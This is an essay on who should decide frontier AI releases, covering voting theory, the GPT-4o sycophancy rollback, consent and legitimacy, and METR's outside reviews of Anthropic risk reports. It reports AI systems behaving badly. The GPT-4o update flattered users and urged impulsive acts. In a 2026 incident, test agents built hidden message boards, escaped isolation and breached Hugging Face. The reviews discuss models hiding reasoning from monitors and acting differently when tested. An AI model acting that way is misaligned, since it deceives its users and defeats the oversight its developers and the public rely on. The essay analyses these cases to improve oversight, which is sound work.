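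The same arithmetic applies to blocking. If five outsiders each hold a veto, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a sound model dangerous, they will block about 41% of sound releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can defeat a resolution.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for instance by accepting a majority vote. They concede that history does not clearly support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A critic emphasized this concession in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the lone actors who turned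 out to be right better than those who did damage, and that defiance may have done good in the past because people were too deferential to authority. AI companies racing one another do not seem too deferential, so the objection from history is weaker for them than for whistleblowers.

### Adding judges to one decision

A majority vote takes the decision away from the most optimistic and most pessimistic members of a group. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in his 1785 jury theorem that if people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The majority also becomes more reliable as the group grows.

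Suppose five judges must say whether a model is safe to release, and each is independently right 70% of the time. Exactly three will be right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Now suppose that in 80% of cases all five share one judgement, perhaps because they have read the same report. In those cases they are right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. In the other 20% they judge independently, and their majority is right 84% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 84%, or about 73%, so the four extra judges add only three percentage points. Even a thousand such judges could not exceed 76%, whereas three fully independent judges reach 78%. A developer that wants better decisions should therefore care more about how independent its advisers are than about how many it has.

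### How well the theorem fits a release decision

Nobody knows whether reviewers of frontier models are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer. For example, five independent reviewers who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 32% of the time. Reviewers of an unfamiliar danger have few past releases to learn from, whereas weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts. Reviewers also cannot see what would have happened if the developer had decided differently.

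Independent judgment is also hard to get. Outsiders who read only the developer's summary of its tests will miss whatever it leaves out. Reviewers from rival companies bring expertise but may overlook the same risks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, both Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found its cases by searching roughly 141,000 old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. A panel drawn from these companies in June might well have told OpenAI that its precautions were normal.

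Career choices can bias a developer's team toward release. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people are unable to undertake a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Researchers who consider frontier models too dangerous to build are presumably less likely to work for the companies that build them, so a vote among insiders leaves many of them out.

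Discussion can spread knowledge, but it can also lead people to copy the most confident speaker. A reasonable compromise is to give every reviewer the same evidence and collect their written judgements separately before they discuss it.

Some release questions don't have the kind of right answer the theorem requires. Accurate, independent judges could agree on whether a filter stops 98% of harmful requests, which is a matter of fact, and still disagree about whether quicker repairs for some companies justify a greater risk to others, because that depends partly on whose interests count.

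Voting may also be a poor way to use reviewers, because one who can demonstrate a defect should outweigh four who failed to find it. Suppose five reviewers search independently, each with a 30% chance of finding a particular defect. At least one will find it about 83% of the time, but a majority will find it only 16% of the time. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here the effect benefits the public, provided the developer checks each report before acting on it. If any single report were enough to stop a launch, false alarms would accumulate just as quickly.

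### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which could harm people who relied on it for emotional support. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

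The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged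 it, but the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it.

OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so readers cannot tell who weighed the testers' doubts against the figures or whether any tester asked for a delay. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions.

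The A/B test shared a bias with the training because both relied partly on whether users approved of an answer. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, although nobody could express it as a score.

An outside psychologist who had talked to the model for a few days might well have recognised and named the problem, and a named defect is harder to dismiss than a feeling. But if the psychologist could only advise, the same people would still have weighed that advice against the same encouraging figures.

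OpenAI probably would not have asked a psychologist anyway. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. Its process included outside red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, for frontier models and risky new products. A rule requiring outside review only for major launches would not have covered this update.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Giving the testers' doubts more weight seems the better remedy for this error, because volunteers may like agreeable answers as much as the users in the A/B test did.

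### The early signs before the attack on Hugging Face

The main model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was never intended for public release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using their improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, Axios reported.

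The agents' activity then caused an internal service to fail on 4 July. The next day, the security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know that the board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

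Staff at OpenAI already had much of the knowledge that the leaders who dealt with the July failure lacked. One team had seen the behaviour in May, and other staff had traced an alert to it in June. Those who let the test continue may also have shared an assumption that odd behaviour in a test was a problem only for the test. That fits the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model.

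Evidence that OpenAI had a stake in the outcome emerged in September. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. A spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes any security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues.

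The emails show that someone raised the risk and that executives gave the release schedule as a reason to continue. They do not show why the staff on call let the test run on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, conducted an independent investigation, but OpenAI describes its subject as the alignment of the models. In the technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

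In one sense, an outsider caught the error. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI says it linked its own agents to the attack four days later. Willison concluded from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found they had already been cancelled (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had brought in the FBI by then, according to The Decoder (*New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, 2026).

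A pre-launch review would never have covered the main model. A specialist who had no part in the tests but had access to the internal records throughout May and June would have had a better chance of spotting the problem. They might have connected the May observation with the June alert and asked why agents that were meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. But access alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff had much of it and did not stop the tests.

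The company would also have had to listen to the specialist. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of other flaws in its systems. The two employees' emails had been no more effective. An outsider with a right to a written answer, or with the power to suspend a test, would have been harder to ignore.

OpenAI has since tried to detect such incidents faster. When it replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay may be an easy test, because OpenAI had already improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. In a separate case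 in September, the system detected a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Such a system could make an outside observer less necessary, but only if the person who receives the alert is prepared to stop the test, and on 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to its cause and let the test continue.

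## Whether the people affected are owed a say

The wish to avoid mistakes gives a developer a reason to listen to outsiders only as long as they help it do so. The argument from legitimacy supplies a separate reason. It holds that people whom a release seriously endangers would be owed a say in the decision because of that danger, even if the developer's judgement were perfect.

Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at finding security flaws, and a criminal uses it to disable the computers at a small hospital with old software. The hospital cancels the operation of a patient who has never used the model. To show that the developer owed her something, the argument needs three premises: that the release imposed a risk on her without her agreement, that anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a say in the decision or at least a justification for it, and that her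 freedom to buy or not buy the model gives her neither.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a risk that someone imposes differs from a misfortune that nobody caused. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, proposes that each person has a right that others not expose her to a risk of harm, although good enough reasons can override it. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson still thinks a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

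Adding up everyone's gains and losses has the same weakness when a developer uses it to decide on a release. The total can favor release because millions of users each save a little time, even if a few thousand hospital patients bear most of the danger.

### The all-affected principle

The second premise is close to what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form, which applies to government decisions. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a claim to vote in another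 country's elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

Many philosophers now apply the principle to companies and even to individuals. Fung and Gray discuss a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This helps some countries but brings worse storms to others, so under the principle the whole world should have a say. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model is in a similar position because it acts from one country, may cause harm in any other and cannot recall the weights.

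People can have influence without having a vote, for example by speaking at a public hearing, protesting or joining a union. Fung and Gray also include a weaker, passive form of influence, in which the law requires a decision-maker to examine how its choice will affect people's interests. Influence could be equal for everyone affected beyond some threshold, or proportional to what each person stands to lose. A proportional rule would give the hospital patient more influence than a customer who has to wait a month for a better chatbot.

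Philosophers disagree about how much the all-affected principle can support. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of it as a warning sign. If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. Others use the principle as a standard for designing institutions, or as the foundation of democracy itself. Most of the criticism is aimed at the last use. Anna Stilz, a contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, objects that a minority with a vote can still lose, and that influence for outsiders can undermine a group's ability to govern itself. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines several possible grounds for an affected person's claim to inclusion, among them fairness and equal relations, and finds them all deficient.

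In *Who Should Decide*, Valentini argues that the effects of a decision often matter to how it should be made without settling who should make it. She lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote. She thought she deserved some influence because she contributed to British society, and that being affected by the result would not have been enough on its own.

Even so, Valentini accepts that political decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere. If that duty extends to companies with similar power, the developer has to consider the hospital patient's interests even if she has no right to help decide.

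### Consent and justification

The simplest way to respect the people affected by a release would be to ask their permission, but a developer would then need everyone's, and under such a rule nobody could do much of anything. Hansson points out that requiring actual consent would let you stop your neighbours from driving, because their cars endanger you, and let them stop you from heating your house with coal.

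He therefore looks for a rule that protects individuals without this result. If each risk had to benefit the person who bears it, most traffic would still be banned, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for you. But you may accept the stranger's driving in return for being able to drive yourself. The exchange can also be indirect, as when you live near a factory that makes something you never use, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes what you do use. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because otherwise a society could give all the dangerous jobs to one class that was only marginally better off than it would be outside that society. His final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

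Under this rule, the developer has to show that the model's total benefits exceed its total harms, and also explain what the patient gains and why her share is fair. It might say that her hospital will get the model early enough to repair its software before criminals have anything similar. Anthropic could have said something like this about Project Glasswing, but only to some patients, because by its own account healthcare was poorly represented among the first partners.

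Buying the product does not amount to consent either. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives two reasons why a technology company cannot base its authority on the terms its users accept. Users have no authority to consent for the other people their consent burdens, and consent carries moral weight only if the person giving it has a reasonable alternative. The patient's case is clearer still, because she accepted no terms. Boycotting the developer would not stop the criminal from using the model.

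The second premise still leaves open whether the people affected are owed a say or a justification. A justification is much easier to provide, since the developer can publish one set of reasons for everybody. It may be enough when those reasons would satisfy any fair-minded person. But when the reasons depend on whose interests come first, the developer has no special authority to decide, and the people at risk have a better claim to a say.

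### Objections to the argument

Companies launch cars, medicines and kitchen appliances without holding a vote, but they follow safety rules that legislatures and public regulators have made, so the public has had an indirect say. The developers of frontier models still write many of the relevant rules themselves. A release also affects rival companies that lose sales, but it would be absurd to give them a say for that reason. Defenders of the principle can avoid this by counting only especially important interests, such as health, and not market share.

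A second common objection is that elected governments already speak for the public. They can do so, and a developer that followed detailed public rules on releases would have a good answer to the patient. But a government speaks for the public only on the questions it deals with, and the laws in force in California and the EU leave most release decisions to the company. Fung argues in *The Principle of Affected Interests* that even if citizens had a perfect relationship with their own state, corporations would still affect them and they would have little influence over those corporations. In any case, the objection supports a larger role for government in release decisions, not leaving them to the developer alone.

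No government represents everyone a release might harm, nobody can assemble all those people, and there is no obvious substitute. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, puts some hope in a scientific panel that the 193 UN member states set up, but the panel assesses evidence and has no power over releases.

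Giving everyone affected a vote would be difficult, but giving them some influence in other ways is much easier. A developer can examine the effects on people abroad, publish its reasons, and consult organisations that represent those most exposed, such as hospitals in countries with few security engineers. It could also support a citizens' assembly with members from many countries. These steps would not reach all eight billion people, but that is a poor reason not to take them.

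The remaining objection, that most people know too little, has some force. Only 24% of the American adults surveyed for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) scored high on a test of what AI could already do. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, notes that any democracy has to settle how much political competence its members need. But the hospital patient doesn't need to know how to test a model to say what a cancelled operation would mean to her. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out the technical means.

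This division is less clear in practice, because people's priorities depend partly on what they believe the risks are. Someone who thinks an attack is impossible will not ask for protection against it. So a developer or government that wants useful views has to inform people about the risks before asking them, which takes time.

### What the heads of developers say

Some of the people who make these decisions accept that they have no mandate. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always advocated regulation.

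Altman has made similar statements for OpenAI. In *Our principles*, the company promises to ensure that key decisions about AI come from democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that he worried in an August interview that a handful of companies or people would end up in control and nobody else would have a say. He has also written that laws and norms have to change democratically, though he expects this to be "messy and slower than we'd like", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

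These admissions make it awkward for either company to claim that its own judgement is enough to authorise a release. But they don't give anyone else that authority, and under OpenAI's framework the chief executive or a delegate still decides. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* asked how democratic control is supposed to work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through Super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit.

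A developer can also deliberate carefully and still lack a mandate. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, grants that Anthropic wrote the principles for its Claude models thoughtfully, but objects that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". He wants public institutions to have the authority to govern AI, but concedes that their form is unsettled.

### Whom people would trust to decide

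Polls can offer evidence of which arrangements people would accept, but they cannot establish what a developer owes anyone. Acceptance matters under the definition of legitimacy in *Democratising AI* (2023), which requires people to accept that the process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result.

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults who should "determine whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked above the companies developing the technology, which came fourth. But among respondents who knew least about AI's abilities, the companies came first. The survey is only indirect evidence about releases because the question concerned development in general. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control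 of advanced AI, published the results.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) addressed the release decision more directly. On 18 and 19 June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported or opposed each of several regulations. Of these adults, 89% supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That wording probably raised the 80% figure, because it leaves out who finds the risk, how large it is and what people would lose by waiting.

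People can want government to have this power without trusting it to use it well. For *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed Americans from 17 to 23 February and asked how much confidence they had in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" and in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly". According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of the 5,119 respondents distrusted the government on this and 59% distrusted the companies.

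If the Pew and Verasight samples represent the same public, at least 47% of Americans distrust the government's regulation of AI and would still let it block a release (67 + 80 − 100). Someone can consistently doubt that officials will use this power well and still prefer that to leaving the developer unchecked. People may also want neither side to act alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September and found that they wanted companies and government to manage AI together.

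Support for an independent body extends beyond the United States. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

### A team that never errs

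Imagine a team that foresees every effect of a release, weighs everyone's interests perfectly, and always chooses the option with the best results overall, but consults nobody and explains nothing. The hospital patient's opinion could not improve its decision. If the team were infallible only about facts, she could still object to how it weighs her safety against other people's convenience.

In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich discuss a similar case, in which the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million to fight AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some people attribute this rise to the foundation's higher pay drawing staff away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should have given the people it meant to help some influence even if it had done only good, because deciding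 what is good for capable adults without asking them fails to treat them as equals.

This complaint against the perfect team is reasonable but limited. If consultation delayed a release that would save lives, many patients would presumably rather have the lives saved. They can fairly ask the team to announce its plans, give its reasons and answer objections, which calls for information and, where time allows, consultation. With a perfect team, verification would find nothing wrong, and a veto could only replace a right decision with a wrong one. The case for those stronger roles is that real teams make mistakes and cannot prove in advance that they haven't.

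### An informed public that wants a dangerous model

Suppose a representative group of citizens spends several days studying a new model for medical research. Most of them want the developer to release it, but specialists object that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The citizens may accept the specialists' estimate, say a 1% chance of a serious attack, and still think that faster cures are worth the risk. The disagreement is then about values, and expertise in biology gives the specialists no greater authority on that question. But if the citizens don't believe the estimate, their vote does nothing to make the model safer. Hansson argues that laypeople may rationally allow for the possibility that experts are wrong. But here the experts could have underestimated the danger as easily as overestimated it, so doubt about their estimate is a reason to test more rather than release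 earlier.

A majority cannot waive other people's claims, even if it has the right facts. An attack could kill people who voted against the release and people in countries that had no vote. Under Hansson's rule, these people would need a fair share of the benefits, which a large majority does not guarantee. The citizens' wishes therefore support giving the model to approved laboratories more strongly than they support publishing its weights.

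The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit, before anyone has a particular model to sell. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists the safety thresholds for a release among the decisions that might deserve a democratic process. Specialists can then check whether a model meets those thresholds. Any veto over releases that could cause irreversible harm should belong to a public authority that answers to the people at risk, because specialists who held it would also be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

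*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that consent includes the ability to withdraw it, and proposes letting the public raise problems collectively once a system is in use. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

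## Testing and review by outside specialists

Specialists who check a developer's claims can examine the model, the developer's written argument that the model is safe, or the company's practices. Suppose a developer claims its new model will not help criminals break into hospital computers. An evaluator gives the model hacking tasks and tries to get past its refusals. A reviewer of the written argument checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and may never use the model. An auditor checks whether staff ran the tests they describe, who read the results, and whether the safeguards also apply to the copies employees use.

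These checks can produce different results. A filter may stop every attack the evaluator tries and still be useless against an employee who can turn it off. The auditor is most likely to notice this weakness.

### From invitation to publication

Outsiders usually see a developer's confidential information under a one-off contract. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the public rarely learns the terms, and developers can substantially influence what the outsiders examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

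METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such review in unusual detail. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, posed a very low risk of sabotage. The company defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The review therefore did not cover other risks, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on whether the company had good reasons for removing the passages it planned to leave out of the public version.

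Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, under which Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report. It also shared sample data from its tests and an internal team's review of the report. The METR team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a joint Slack channel.

Specialists who review a written argument mostly ask questions instead of running experiments, as testers would. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak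 evidence.

For one item on the checklist, METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave such reasoning out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, and investigated further only after METR asked for details. It then found evidence in its own records that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

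Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. METR compared the full report with the public one and judged the redactions to be small and reasonable. They covered technical details of training and research. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text.

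METR published its findings on 28 October, 69 days after the review began. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue goals of its own without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. The review improved the report but came too late to affect the launch of either model.

### What evaluators can see

Evaluators also depend on what the developer lets them use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and the time available.

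With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete, so evaluators can study the model's internal computations and fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine these types of access with different amounts of information.

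| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

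Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can take over a company's network. If it succeeds at AL1, they have their answer, but if it fails they learn much less, because the model may have refused, lacked a suitable tool or failed on purpose. At AL2 they can measure its performance more precisely and compare their results with the developer's own tests, which helps them find out why it failed. At AL3 they can also fine-tune the model to see whether the ability emerges. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, although it can't prove that nobody will ever find a better method of drawing it out.

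Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and rerun them. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, so a longer test also benefits a developer that believes its model is safe.

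The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues interpret each of their access levels as matching one of the standards the code mentions, from current "best practice" at AL1 to "more innovative" processes at AL3. They expect these standards to change.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An evaluator with complete access to one model may still know almost nothing about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in their conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly assess only a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

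To compare the levels, suppose a developer says that it monitors every model its employees use. This claim matters because monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that escaped in July 2026.

- At AAL-1, auditors could stage some misbehaviour on the system the company gives them and establish that the monitor catches it. They could not establish that the company uses the monitor on its other models.
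- At AAL-2, they could interview engineers and compare the monitoring records with the company's list of models in use. They might find a model that nobody was monitoring, but they would probably miss one that was not on the list.
- At AAL-3, they might compile the list themselves from records of computing use, which would probably expose an accidental omission. Staff who had falsified those records could still deceive them.
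- At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They still could not promise that the monitor would recognise a kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought of.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now every outside review depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

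An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain from demand for them. However, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

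### METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

METR has reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports since the 2025 pilot. In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its review 29 days later. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

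A second review, from 6 March to 27 April, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic based its case that the model could not do so mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines closely. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would therefore have got the same unanimous result whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

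Five employees initially answered differently from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also objected to the wider argument of Anthropic's report, which treated ruling out full automation as enough to consider the risk low. If AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

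METR (2026) would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that the model was incapable of such work and nobody had credibly reported otherwise in months of public use. A reviewer advising on the launch itself would not have had the evidence from public use, and METR says it would probably have asked for much more information in that position. The review's practical effect was that METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

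Anthropic could veto publication of that review, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything.

Anthropic's redactions became a problem in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Members of METR's team had some disagreements about the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly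 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not check METR's reasons because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

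Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious, since a faster race is dangerous whoever starts it. But it applies most strongly to the most informative evidence, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing text would have helped a rival.

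Redactions do not always do this much damage. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. The companies had no right to approve the resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also assured readers that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

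Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the autumn review's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR can publish its opinion in the meantime, but Anthropic does not have to act on it.

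### Testing a model before its release

METR has taken four to eleven weeks to review a company's written case, while tests of a new model often have to fit into the last days before launch. A badly designed test can mislead everyone who reads the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, gives advice on how to avoid this.

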